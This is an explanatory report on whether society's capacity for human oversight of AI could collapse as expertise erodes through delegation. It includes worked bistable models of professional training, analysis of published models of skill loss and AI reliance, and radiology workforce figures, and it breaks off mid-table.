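# Does society's capacity for human oversight have a collapse threshold?

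## What a collapse threshold in human oversight would be

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what an AI system produces, correct its mistakes, and take the work back when it fails. In a hospital where AI reads X-rays and other scans first, for example, the software marks suspected abnormalities and a doctor decides whether to agree. The doctor has to find tumours the software missed, dismiss shadows it mistook for tumours, and read all the day's scans alone when the software is down. A society has oversight capacity to the extent that its people can judge, correct or replace the work of AI systems without relying on those systems. As hospitals and other institutions delegate more of their work to AI, that capacity may shrink in proportion, or it may hold up for a long time and then collapse.

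Part of the capacity for oversight is each doctor's unaided skill, meaning how well they read a scan with the AI switched off. But a hospital also depends on radiologists it does not employ, because it hires from the wider profession, calls in consultants, and answers to regulators who need their own experts. Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, therefore treats deep expertise as a pool that a whole profession shares and no employer owns. The expertise stock is the number of people in that pool, often given as a share of the number before delegation began.

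Retirement reduces the stock of experts every year, and training refills it. A future radiologist studies medicine, then spends years drafting reports on real scans for a senior colleague to correct, taking on harder cases as the corrections grow fewer. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes the same sequence of limited tasks, review and mentorship across complex professions. Lovett adds that most employers never trained juniors for the sake of the profession. They hired them to do routine work, and new experts were a by-product. If AI does the routine work, this source of new experts disappears too. Medicine is partly protected because its rules require supervised practice whether or not a hospital needs the labour. Some experts also arrive by routes that do not depend on the present stock, such as learning from books or migrating from abroad, and these make up the outside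 inflow.

### Bainbridge's argument about automation

The worry that automation wears down the people who supervise it long predates modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate whatever they can specify and leave a human operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Operators who take over from an automated system need skills that fade without use. Those who once controlled the plant by hand lose their sense of when and how much to adjust it, so they may overcorrect and make the process oscillate when they return to the controls. Their knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall what they use often and build such knowledge only by acting and seeing the result, for which classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Operators usually have to take over when something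 has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but lack of practice has left them with less.

Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. It is also odd to ask operators to judge the decisions of a machine that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

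Bainbridge also reports "some concern" that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She gives no data for this, but it extends her argument from one person's rusty skills to a shrinking supply of skilled people. She suggests remedies such as a short period of manual control in every shift or regular practice on a simulator, so in her account automation does harm where operators aren't given practice. Her argument doesn't imply a sudden collapse and fits a gradual loss of skill just as well.

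### Does checking need people who could do the work?

The question rests on the assumption that people can check work well only if they could do it themselves. If people who had never learned to read a scan could reliably check a hospital's AI scan readings, a shortage of radiologists would not weaken that oversight.

Lovett's case for the assumption depends on what kind of error the checker must find. People who have only ever worked alongside AI can learn what he calls surface validation, which means spotting a report that contradicts itself or makes no sense. To catch a report that is fluent and consistent but wrong about the patient, the reader must know what the scan shows. The World Economic Forum's 2026 article *The oversight paradox* reduces the point to a test of whether the person overseeing the system could still do the job without it.

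This may not hold everywhere, because some results are easier to check than to produce. A biopsy shows whether a shadow on a scan was a tumour, and the pathologist who examines the tissue doesn't need to know how to read scans. But doctors only biopsy shadows that someone has flagged, so this check catches false alarms and leaves missed tumours undetected until the patient falls ill. How much professional work resembles each case is an empirical question, and there are some experiments on it. Lovett also grants that his argument assumes AI systems still need human checking in consequential work. If they became reliable without it, he would expect a different problem, the displacement of workers.

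Oversight requires more than skilled people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says meaningful oversight requires people to be able to monitor a system in real time and override it, which may be impractical where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act at superhuman speed and scale. A country could therefore keep all its experts and still lose control. The supply of expertise is one necessary part of oversight, and the part that might have a collapse threshold.

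### Gradual decline and collapse

Suppose that 500 radiologists retire in a country each year and 500 finish their training. The stock of radiologists stays at the same level, called a steady state, because gains and losses balance. If half the hospitals stop training and the rest go on producing 250 radiologists a year, the stock shrinks until only 250 retire each year, which happens when it has reached half its old size. This is gradual decline, in which the loss is proportionate to the cause.

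A collapse threshold is a critical value beyond which the number of experts falls to a much lower level instead of declining in proportion to the cause. For this to happen, the loss of experts must lead to further losses. Experts train the next experts, so having fewer of them may mean fewer newcomers, and then fewer experts still. The remaining teachers may be able to prevent this if each has room for another trainee. If they don't have room, the number of experts can pass a point below which it keeps falling on its own, even if no more hospitals stop training. A numerical model can test whether ordinary assumptions about teaching and retirement produce such a threshold.

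Models that contain such a threshold are usually bistable, meaning that they have two stable steady states under the same conditions and the starting point determines which one the system reaches. Two countries with identical software and rules could then end up with very different numbers of radiologists only because one started with more.

The companion property is hysteresis, meaning that a loss does not reverse when the condition that caused it returns to its earlier value. For example, hospitals that switch the AI off and reopen their training posts might find too few people left who can teach. In the simulations in *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), people relearn at a speed that depends on how much skill they still have, so someone who has lost nearly all of it barely recovers after the AI is gone.

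A threshold good is a shared benefit that exists only if contributions reach a minimum. A bridge is a typical example, because it is useless if it stops two thirds of the way across the river. If the stock of expertise has a collapse threshold, a profession's ability to renew itself is a threshold good, and hospitals contribute to it by continuing to provide training.

### Four quantities that go by the name of "threshold"

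Writers on AI and skill use "threshold" for at least four different quantities, and a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

Park and colleagues express AI capability as a fraction of expert human performance. In their simulations, human skill falls steeply when that fraction is around 0.85. People keep more than four fifths of their skill at 0.80 and about a sixth at 0.90. The paper estimates the fraction for real systems from exam and benchmark scores and puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 0.86. By that estimate, AI passed the threshold years ago. But exam scores are a crude measure of professional work, and the simulated threshold depends on the model's assumptions. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a related result in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their economic model, people who receive accurate advice fitted to their own case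 put less effort into the learning that builds the community's shared knowledge. Once the advice is accurate enough, the steady state with high knowledge disappears, and shared knowledge collapses from any starting point.

The same model also has a tipping point in how much shared knowledge remains. The policy summary from the MIT Stone Center pairs a temporary moratorium on such AI, to rebuild the stock of knowledge above the tipping point, with a permanent cap on accuracy afterward. The model describes knowledge held by a whole community, so applying the result to a head count of radiologists is an analogy. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) has a similar structure, with a stable state at zero capacity, a stable high state, and an unstable level between them. Capacity below that level falls toward zero, while capacity above it moves toward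 the high state.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models how a single learner's skill changes with reliance on AI. If the learner delegates a fixed share of tasks, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. If reliance grows whenever the AI does better than the learner, the learner ends up with either high skill and little reliance or low skill and nearly complete reliance. The threshold between these outcomes depends on how skilled the learner already is, and a beginner can cross it with quite modest use. The model is qualitative and is not calibrated to real people. Even if it is right, it does not imply that a profession has a collapse threshold, because thousands of radiologists could each cross a personal threshold in different years, and the profession's total skill would decline gradually.

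The *share of human-run institutions* is the proportion of institutions in a field where people still do the core work and train newcomers. A hospital that owns AI software still counts if its juniors handle real cases unaided. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models firms in which AI covers the routine tasks. In that model, a firm develops its own senior staff only if it gives juniors harder work without help, holds them responsible for it, and accepts lower quality in the meantime. The paper allows that individuals may still become experts in other ways.

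These quantities affect one another. As AI becomes more capable, people tend to rely on it more, and the human-run share determines how many newcomers enter the stock. But a hospital that limits delegation cannot make the world's AI less capable, and it cannot tell from how well it looks after its own staff whether the profession will survive. Of the four quantities, only the human-run share bears directly on partial restraint, where some institutions limit delegation and others do not.

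### What follows for partial restraint

The two possibilities give different advice. In the table, 30 per cent is a purely illustrative figure for the threshold.

| Human-run share | No collapse threshold | Collapse threshold at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 40 per cent | The stock settles near 40 per cent of its old size | The stock shrinks but survives |
| Stays at 20 per cent | The stock settles near 20 per cent | The stock runs down to a very low level |
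| Keeps falling | The stock keeps falling with it | The stock drops away after the share passes 30 per cent |

Without a threshold, each hospital that keeps relying on radiologists preserves its own portion of the stock, whatever the others do, and erosion continues only if the human-run share keeps falling. With a threshold, restraint can be enough to sustain the profession while the human-run share is above the critical level. Below that level, restraint mostly delays the decline, because trained radiologists keep working until they retire, though inflow from outside may preserve a remnant. One more hospital's restraint matters a great deal near the threshold and little far from it, so each hospital's choice depends on a guess about what the others will do.

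The number of skilled overseers could become too small even if it declined proportionately, without a collapse. If a fifth as many radiologists had to check five times as many AI readings, a country might lack adequate oversight. That shortfall would go away once hospitals resumed training, whereas a collapse with hysteresis might persist.

Watching a profession is a slow way to tell the two cases apart, because the stock lags behind the decisions that shape it. Lovett gives the example of an employer that stops hiring juniors in 2023. The market for experienced staff still looks healthy because it reflects training from 2003 to 2020, and he places the shortage between 2030 and 2045. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) likewise warns that checking may hold up today while the pool of future checkers shrinks. With or without a threshold, the stock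 keeps falling for a working generation after the human-run share stops changing, so a decline that continues for ten years after the last hospital changed its policy does not prove collapse.

### Why institutions delegate anyway

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to expect that the human-run share will not stay where it is. The paper looks beyond oversight and argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small replacements of human work, without any AI system seizing power. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage against firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. According to the paper, those who resist this pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". It also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which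 firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A medical student who thinks that software will soon read scans has a reason to choose a specialty other than radiology now, so fewer radiologists are trained even before the software is ready.

Lovett's account of the incentive is more specific to training. An employer that cuts a junior post keeps all the savings, while the whole profession loses a future expert. The employer can still hire experienced people whom others trained.

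If these arguments are right, the case without a threshold is worse than it looks, because the stock falls as the share keeps falling. But the arguments rest on incentives, not on measurements of how fast any share is falling. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, so would some of the pressure on those who hold out. The pressure also varies by field. Lovett expects software engineering, financial analysis and legal research to be more exposed, and thinks regulation and the visible consequences of errors will slow the process in medicine and engineering without stopping it.

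## A worked model of a profession that trains its own successors

A short model can show which assumptions about teaching and retirement produce a collapse threshold. The one below is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are not estimates for any real profession.

Let x be the expertise stock, with x = 1 for a full profession, and let s be the human-run share. Assume careers last thirty years on average, so that one thirtieth of the experts leave each year. A full profession needs that many newcomers each year to stay the same size. The three cases below differ only in where the newcomers come from.

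The model's rate of leaving is realistic for radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every radiology department in the UK's National Health Service, found that 3.1 per cent of consultants (fully trained senior doctors) left in 2025. It forecasts that 21 per cent will retire within five years and 39 per cent within ten, or nearly 5 per cent of those remaining each year. If people left faster and training sped up to match, everything in the model would happen sooner, but the stock would settle at the same levels.

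### Case A: newcomers depend only on training posts

Suppose that every human-run hospital trains the same number of newcomers each year, whatever happens elsewhere. Newcomers then amount to s/30 a year and departures to x/30, so

change in x per year = (s − x)/30.

The stock stops changing when x = s. If 60 per cent of hospitals remain human-run, the profession settles at 60 per cent of its old size from any starting point, closing half the remaining gap every 21 years. The model has no collapse threshold and no hysteresis. If the other hospitals reopen their posts, the stock climbs back at the same pace.

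UK radiology looks partly like this case, in which training posts are the bottleneck. About eleven doctors applied for each first-year training post in 2025, and the posts have been at least 99 per cent full since 2013. According to the census, much of the problem is money. English hospital trusts must pay half the annual cost of each post, so some decline posts they are offered.

### Case B: newcomers also need experts to teach them

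A training post is of little use without someone to correct the trainee's reports. UK consultant radiologists spend 23 per cent of their time teaching or supervising, and 83 per cent of the doctors who lead radiology departments told the Royal College of Radiologists that staff shortages were affecting training. The American Association of Colleges of Nursing's *Nursing Faculty Shortage Fact Sheet* reports that US nursing schools turned away 92,672 qualified applications in 2025, and that most schools named a lack of teachers as a top reason. Doctoral programmes, which produce many of the teachers, turned away 10,359, partly because they were short of teachers themselves.

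The nursing figures show that a shortage of teachers can limit intake, but not that a smaller profession teaches less. American nursing schools lose teachers largely because clinical work pays better, rather than because there are too few nurses.

To put teachers into the model, suppose that newcomers per year are

(s/30) × (1 + k²)x² / (x² + k²).

The number k sets how small the profession must become before teaching runs short. The factor (1 + k²) makes the expression equal s/30 when x = 1, so a full profession with every hospital human-run replaces itself exactly. With k = 0.25, a profession at half its old size trains 85 per cent of the newcomers its open posts would normally produce, because the remaining experts take on more trainees each. At a quarter of its old size it trains 53 per cent, and at a tenth only 15 per cent.

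The square in the formula makes teaching fall so fast at the bottom. One justification for it is that a shortage of experts reduces both the number of people who can teach and the time each of them has for teaching. If half the experts leave and each remaining expert has half as much time to teach, teaching falls to a quarter. UK department heads complain about the loss of teaching time. AI could in principle relieve this by freeing experts' time, but nearly three-quarters of UK departments that use AI to help interpret images say it has not changed their workload.

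The steady states follow from setting newcomers equal to departures. One solution is x = 0, since a profession with no experts trains nobody. For any other solution, dividing both sides by x and rearranging gives

x² − s(1 + k²)x + k² = 0,

which has the two solutions

x = [s(1 + k²) ± √(s²(1 + k²)² − 4k²)] / 2.

The larger solution is a stable steady state and the smaller is a tipping point, below which departures outnumber newcomers and the stock shrinks to zero.

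Both solutions exist only if the quantity under the square root is not negative, which requires s to be at least 2k/(1 + k²). For k = 0.25 this critical share is 0.5/1.0625, or about 47 per cent. As s falls toward it, the steady state and the tipping point approach each other and meet at x = k, a quarter of the old size. Below the critical share, the only steady state is x = 0. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation, and the review *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) describes it as the most common way for a system with several stable states to lose one of them.

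The table shows the level at which the stock settles if it starts full. The last column is for Case C, discussed below, in which a few experts also arrive from outside.

| Human-run share | Case A: posts only | Case B: posts and teachers | Tipping point in Case B | Case C: outside inflow of 0.05 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 106% |
| 80% | 80% | 77% | 8% | 83% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% | 12% | 59% |
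| 50% | 50% | 36% | 18% | 46% |
| 45% | 45% | 0 | none | 39% |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | none | 30% |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | none | 8% |

Down to a share of about 60 per cent, the posts-only case and the case with teachers are hard to tell apart. The margin for accidents shrinks first. With every hospital human-run, a sudden shock would have to remove about 94 per cent of the experts to push the profession past its tipping point. At a share of 50 per cent, losing slightly more than half of the remaining experts would do it. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001), a review of lakes, coral reefs, forests and other systems, reports that ecosystems also usually lose resilience before they switch to another state.

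### Why restoring the old share may not restore the profession

Suppose the stock has fallen to 5 per cent when every hospital becomes human-run again (s = 1). The tipping point is then 6.25 per cent, so the profession keeps shrinking even though every post is open. This is hysteresis in its strictest form. *Pretty darn good control* (2023), a paper on managing fisheries and other wild populations, traces it to a 1977 ecological model by Robert May.

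The steady-state equation also gives the share needed to stop the decline at any given stock x, which is (x² + k²)/((1 + k²)x). A profession at 25 per cent of its old size recovers if the share rises above 47 per cent. At 10 per cent, it needs a share above 68 per cent. At 6.25 per cent, it needs every hospital just to hold steady, and below that no share is enough. The loss can therefore still be reversed for a time after the share passes the threshold, but the share needed rises as the stock falls below 25 per cent.

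### A collapse that takes generations

The threshold concerns where the stock ends up, and the stock can take a very long time to get there. At a share of 45 per cent and a stock of 25 per cent, newcomers each year amount to 0.797 per cent of the full profession and departures to 0.833 per cent, so the stock falls by about 0.04 percentage points a year. Starting from a full profession at that share, the stock takes about 190 years to fall to 30 per cent and another 245 to fall to 20 per cent.

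The cause is a bottleneck that *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026) calls a "ghost". Just past a fold, the steady state has vanished, but gains and losses still nearly cancel near where it was. The bottleneck weakens further from the threshold. At a share of 30 per cent, the stock halves in about 35 years and falls to a tenth after about 150. In this model, the stock declines fastest when training stops everywhere, and even then it takes 21 years to halve.

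The retirement lag makes a head count a slow test for collapse, and a nearby threshold makes it slower. After thirty years at a share of 45 per cent, the stock stands at 65 per cent if newcomers depend only on posts and at 64 per cent if they also depend on teachers. After sixty years the figures are 52 and 48 per cent. The first profession is heading for a stable 45 per cent and the second for extinction, but a census with ordinary errors could not distinguish them for most of a working lifetime. Statistical warning signs may not help much either. According to *No warning for slow transitions*, a slow system can look settled while it is already moving to its other state, and the usual indicators of lost resilience need more data in such systems.

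A slow decline also leaves time to act. Hughes, Linares and colleagues argue in *Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts* that slow shifts in ecosystems are easy to miss or deny, but leave a window in which to return to safer conditions. In the model, raising the share from 45 to 50 per cent rescues the profession if it happens before the stock falls below 18 per cent.

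### How much depends on the formula

The critical share of 47 per cent is not a forecast, because it depends on the value chosen for k. If teaching runs short only when the profession is very small (k = 0.1), the critical share is about 20 per cent. If teaching runs short early (k = 0.5), it is 80 per cent.

The threshold depends on the square. With a simple proportion instead, newcomers per year are (s/30)(1 + k)x/(x + k), and the stock settles at s(1 + k) − k. With k = 0.25, that is 50 per cent of the old size at a share of 60 per cent and 31 per cent at a share of 45 per cent, and it falls smoothly to zero at a share of 20 per cent. The profession can still die out, but without a jump, and any surviving remnant regrows once the share goes back above 20 per cent. Dependence on teachers therefore does not produce a sudden loss unless teaching falls more than in proportion to the number of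 experts, at least when experts are few. I know of no measurement that settles whether it does.

The model counts newcomers as experts at once, whereas UK radiology training took 5.8 years on average in 2021–25. Including that delay would change the timetable but not the steady states. The model also takes the share as given, although hospitals may delegate more as experts become scarce. Reliance that responds to skill can create a threshold by itself, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

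The model also leaves out chance, which matters in small professions. *Demographic noise can promote abrupt transitions in ecological systems* (Majumder, Das and colleagues, 2021) shows that chance births and deaths can make a small population collapse abruptly where a large one with the same interactions would decline smoothly. A specialty with a few dozen members might therefore have a threshold that the equations above miss.

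### Case C: some experts arrive from outside

So far, every newcomer has come from the profession's own training posts. The model can also include a constant outside inflow of c/30 a year. At c = 0.05, outsiders supply 5 per cent of the intake that a full profession needs. For a profession the size of UK radiology, with the equivalent of 4,396 full-time consultants, that is about seven people a year.

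Ecologists have long used the resulting equation. The review *Network resilience* (2020) presents it as the minimal model of an ecosystem with alternative stable states. The equation has a constant gain, a loss proportional to the current amount, and a second gain that rises along an S-shaped curve as that amount grows.

To find when the jump disappears, turn the question round and ask what share would hold the stock steady at a given level x. The answer is

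s = (x − c)(x² + k²) / ((1 + k²)x²).

If this required share always rises with x, each share has exactly one steady state, so no jump can occur. Differentiating shows that this happens when x³ − k²x + 2ck² never goes below zero. That expression is smallest at x = k/√3, where it equals 2k²(c − k/(3√3)). So the jump disappears for every share once c exceeds k/(3√3), which is about 0.048 for k = 0.25.

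With c = 0.05, just above that value, the stock settles at about 39 per cent when the share is 45 per cent, whereas without outsiders it would eventually reach zero. When the share is 30 per cent, the stock settles at only about 8 per cent. The settled stock halves, from 23 to 11 per cent, as the share falls from 37 to 35 per cent, so there is now a steep decline in place of the threshold. A regulator trying to keep enough radiologists might notice little difference while the stock is falling, but restoring the share can reverse this decline.

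A much smaller inflow is enough to remove the worst kind of hysteresis, in which a collapse is permanent. Once c exceeds about 0.015, or two people a year in a profession the size of UK radiology, the profession eventually recovers from any decline if every hospital becomes human-run again. The decline still includes a sudden drop. Park and colleagues' model of individual skill has a comparable term, a constant of 0.01 for relearning from near zero, and it stays bistable too.

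The size of the outside inflow would vary widely between professions. It is probably large in programming, which many people learn on their own, and small in surgery. Migration looks like a big source for UK radiology, since 38 per cent of its consultants earned their medical degree abroad, up from 29 per cent in 2015. But some of them trained as radiologists in Britain and needed British teachers.

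Migration also counts as outside inflow only while the sending countries keep training experts. If hospitals everywhere delegate the same work, the inflow shrinks just when it is needed. *Tipping points emerge from weak mutualism in metacommunities* analyses populations that sustain one another through migration, and finds that a small fall in the migration rate past a critical point can take the whole network from a healthy size to extinction.

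### From one profession to a whole society

A society needs overseers in many fields, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold in all of them. Ten professions like the one with teachers and no outside inflow might have collapse thresholds at human-run shares of 20, 25, 30 per cent and so on up to 65. If the share falls slowly and equally in all ten, the first profession fails when the share drops below 65 per cent, the next below 60, and the last below 20. Someone who measured only the total number of experts would see a nearly steady decline and might conclude that none of the professions had a threshold.

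Ecologists have studied this problem. *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems* (2005) simulated landscapes made of patches that flip at different levels of stress. Without movement between patches, the landscape as a whole changed gradually, but it still showed hysteresis, because each patch flipped back at a different stress level from the one at which it had first flipped. The same would hold for the ten professions. Their total could decline smoothly even if the losses in each profession were hard to undo.

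The result changes if professions depend on one another. Suppose that each failure raises the thresholds of all the surviving professions by 5 percentage points. When the share drops to 64 per cent, the profession with a threshold of 65 fails. This raises the next threshold from 60 to 65, which is above 64, so that profession fails too. The third profession's threshold has risen twice, from 55 to 65, so it also fails. All ten professions fail this way without any further fall in the share.

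If each failure raises the other thresholds by only 2 points, the second threshold rises to 62 and the first failure doesn't trigger a second. The links still matter, because the remaining professions fail at intervals of 3 points instead of 5, and the last fails at 38 per cent instead of 20.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the classic example of such sensitivity. In a crowd of 100 people, one will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needs one rioter is replaced by a second person who needs two, only one person riots. But Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such details. The exact tipping value in the ten-profession example deserves no weight, but the difference between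 weak and strong links probably does.

Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2014), in *Coupled catastrophes*, studied the mechanism more formally, using linked systems that each have a fold like the one derived above. A link from one system to another moves the second system's tipping point. It holds the second system back from tipping while the first is in its original state, and pushes it toward tipping once the first has switched. A link between professions would thus protect the second profession until the first failed, then make the second more likely to fail too. They also found that a shift can skip a system. The first system's switch can move a second system slightly, not enough to tip it but enough to tip a third that is close to its own tipping point. The failure of a large profession could in this way bring down a small and distant one while the professions between them survived.

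Real professions might be linked through universities, regulators and courts. Universities are the most obvious candidate, since a medical school that cannot find radiologists has fewer people to teach surgeons and emergency doctors to read scans. If regulators cannot hire people able to judge an AI system in one field, they may approve it on weaker evidence, and employers in neighbouring fields could cite the approval as a precedent. Courts rely on expert witnesses to decide whether an employer was negligent. Without such witnesses, careless delegation carries less legal risk, which might lower the human-run share in other professions.

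These links are plausible, but their strength is unknown, and the figures of 2 and 5 points are invented. The nursing shortage involves a university bottleneck within one profession, so it isn't evidence about spread between professions. If the links are strong, the most fragile profession matters far more than its size suggests. In the example with 5-point links, giving that profession a human-run share high enough to keep it alive would protect the other nine until the share elsewhere fell below 60 per cent.

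## Models of reliance on AI and shared knowledge

The model in the previous section takes the human-run share as given, but a radiologist who has become slow at reading scans alone has more reason to accept the software's reading. Four models from 2026 include such choices. All four can produce a sudden loss, but the trigger differs among them, and only one has a collapse threshold in the share of people who keep working without AI.

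### One learner whose reliance follows results

Huang and Vishnoi describe a learner by two numbers. Skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the learner does a task alone. Reliance, p, is the fraction of tasks the learner hands to an AI system. Skill grows on the tasks the learner does alone and decays toward zero on the rest. A constant, Δ, sets how strong this decay is relative to the growth.

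If p never changes, skill settles at

θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

from any starting value between 0 and 1. With Δ = 2, the paper's default, this simplifies to (1 − p)/(1 + p). A learner who delegates a tenth of the tasks keeps 82 per cent of full skill, one who delegates a third keeps half, and one who delegates four fifths keeps 11 per cent. The first tenth costs the most, but there is no jump, and skill returns to its old level when reliance does.

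The paper then lets reliance respond to results, so that p rises when the AI's expected error is smaller than the learner's and falls when it is larger. If the AI and the learner both have a skill of 0.5, the formula above implies that delegating a third of the tasks would hold the learner at 0.5. A learner who delegates more than a third becomes less skilled than the AI, so reliance rises and skill falls further, until the learner delegates everything and has no skill left. A learner who delegates less than a third becomes more skilled than the AI, relies on it less and less, and ends with full skill and no delegation.

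The threshold is therefore in the learner's starting position, and it exists because reliance depends on a comparison of results. A better AI makes it easier to cross. A learner who matches an AI rated 0.8 crosses it by delegating more than one task in nine, and with an AI rated 0.9 the limit is one in nineteen. Early results may not show that the learner has crossed it, because work done with AI can be better than unaided work for some time before it becomes worse than what the learner would have achieved without AI.

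Huang and Vishnoi find the same two end states in several variants, including one in which the learner also learns from the AI while delegating. Because the model is uncalibrated, the fractions above only illustrate how it works, and the contrast between fixed and responsive reliance matters more. A hospital that makes its trainees read a set proportion of scans unaided fixes p, and the low-skill end state then disappears. If skill decayed as fast as Δ = 2 implies, trainees could delegate at most one scan in nine and still keep 80 per cent of full skill.

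### A population whose members copy one another

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which each person works either unaided or with AI. In the main example, an unaided worker's earnings equal their skill, which is at most 1. An AI user earns b − cx, where b is the benefit of using AI, x is the fraction of people who use it, and c measures how much value AI-assisted work loses as more people produce similar things. From time to time, each person observes someone else at random and tends to copy their way of working if it pays better. A few people also switch at random, at a rate m. Skill rises toward 1 during unaided work and falls toward a floor, η, during AI use.

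More AI use has two opposite effects on people's choices. It erodes skill, so unaided work pays less and AI looks more attractive. It also crowds the market with similar output, so AI work pays less. The difference between the two effects is

Γ = (1 − η) − c.

The population can have two stable states only if Γ > 8m, which means that skill erosion must outweigh crowding by a margin that increases with random switching, m. In the main example, η = 0, c = 0.25 and m = 0.002, so Γ is 0.75, well above the required 0.016.

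Suppose the benefit of AI, b, rises slowly from a low level. Almost everyone works unaided until b reaches about 0.925, and then nearly everyone switches to AI. If b falls again, people keep using AI until it drops to about 0.325. Random switching brings these two points closer together. Without it, they would be 1, where AI matches the payoff of a fully skilled person, and 0.25, where the benefit of AI work no longer offsets the loss from crowding.

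At b = 0.6 both states are stable. People in the high-use state earn about 0.35 each, but would earn close to 1 if they all worked unaided. They stay in that state because anyone who goes back to unaided work starts with almost no skill and earns almost nothing, so nobody copies that person.

In this model, the lock-in comes from people's choices rather than from lost skill itself. Skill recovers at a speed proportional to the remaining gap, so someone who has lost all of it regains 63 per cent in one unit of the model's learning time. If everyone stopped using AI until their skills had recovered, they would keep working unaided afterwards, provided that b was below 0.925.

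Average skill in any steady state is 1 − (1 − η)x, so it falls linearly, without a jump, as AI use x spreads. The cliff is therefore in the benefit of AI. A rule that held x at one half would leave average skill midway between full skill and the floor, η.

Frigerio and colleagues also show that the lock-in weakens when the model tracks each person's skill separately. People who still work unaided are better than average, so the spread of AI doesn't devalue their work as quickly. When skills change about as fast as people switch their way of working, the two jump points move from 0.325 and 0.925 to 0.79 and 0.96. When skills change nearly three times as fast as people switch, the two points merge and the jump vanishes. The population may then split into people with nearly full skill and people with almost none, with the same average skill as a population in which everyone is mediocre. The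 split is probably better for oversight, because a hospital with a difficult scan needs someone who can read it, and two people with half the skill may be no substitute.

The crowding term suits writing and design, where originality has value, but hardly fits radiology, because a correct reading loses nothing when another doctor reaches the same one. Without crowding, Γ is larger and a return to unaided work is harder. Frigerio and colleagues find this when they weaken crowding by making AI outputs more varied: the lower jump point falls from 0.79 to 0.65, while the upper one barely moves. A higher floor removes the lock-in. With the main example's numbers, Γ drops below 8m if AI users keep more than about 73 per cent of their unaided skill, so AI tools that make people do part of the work could prevent a lock-in.

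### The 0.85 capability threshold

Frigerio and colleagues list easy relearning among the limitations of their model, and Park and colleagues make the opposite assumption. With H for skill and D for the fraction of tasks delegated, their first equation is

change in H = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD.

In the first equation, the first term is learning and the second is forgetting. Learning is proportional to practice, 1 − D, and to the skill a person already has plus a small constant, 0.01. In the second equation, delegation grows when the AI's capability, K, exceeds the person's skill, and peers who delegate add pressure to do the same.

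Because learning needs existing skill, recovery starts very slowly. If the AI disappears and people practise full time, someone at half of full skill reaches 73 per cent in one unit of time (1/α), while someone starting from zero reaches 1.7 per cent. Park and colleagues call complete dependence practically irreversible and write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover.

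The paper's equation supports a weaker conclusion. Learning speeds up as skill returns, so a person who starts from zero needs about 4.6 units of time to reach half of full skill and another 2.9 to reach 95 per cent. The paper's sensitivity test fits this pattern, since raising the constant 25-fold, from 0.01 to 0.25, shortens recovery only 2.8-fold. In the model, losing all skill rather than half of it more than doubles the time to recover but doesn't prevent recovery, as long as people stop delegating.

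The 0.85 threshold comes from a simulation of 100 people with random variation, peer pressure, an AI that can do 70 per cent of the tasks, and a 5 per cent chance at each step that the AI is down. In the equations alone, the state with full skill and no delegation stays stable until K reaches 1, where the AI matches the best human performance. In the simulation, chance events push people past their tipping points earlier. Park and colleagues place the threshold where the curve of final skill against K is steepest. Near that point, raising K by 0.01 lowers final skill by about 12 percentage points. Under other assumptions about forgetting, learning and peer pressure, the steepest point falls between 0.82 and 0.92. The cliff occurs as AI capability rises, and like the learner's cliff in the first model, it depends on people adjusting their reliance to results. The assumption about relearning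 makes the loss hard to reverse.

The calibration is weak. Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate β separately for students, endoscopists, GPS users and pilots, using one figure for each group. As they acknowledge, one parameter can always be fitted to one number. They also treat the pilots' 38 per cent failure rate on a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill.

A larger test uses 102 average scores from 15 countries on PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, the model accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation. But this test uses internet-use data for delegation and runs only the skill equation, which doesn't include the AI's capability, so we can't tell from the good fit whether a capability threshold exists. Park and colleagues write that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable states, and they call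 the threshold a hypothesis.

Their simulations of compulsory practice are more useful for judging partial restraint. With K at 0.9, the simulated people had to do a fixed fraction of tasks without AI.

| Tasks done without AI by rule | Final skill (full skill = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

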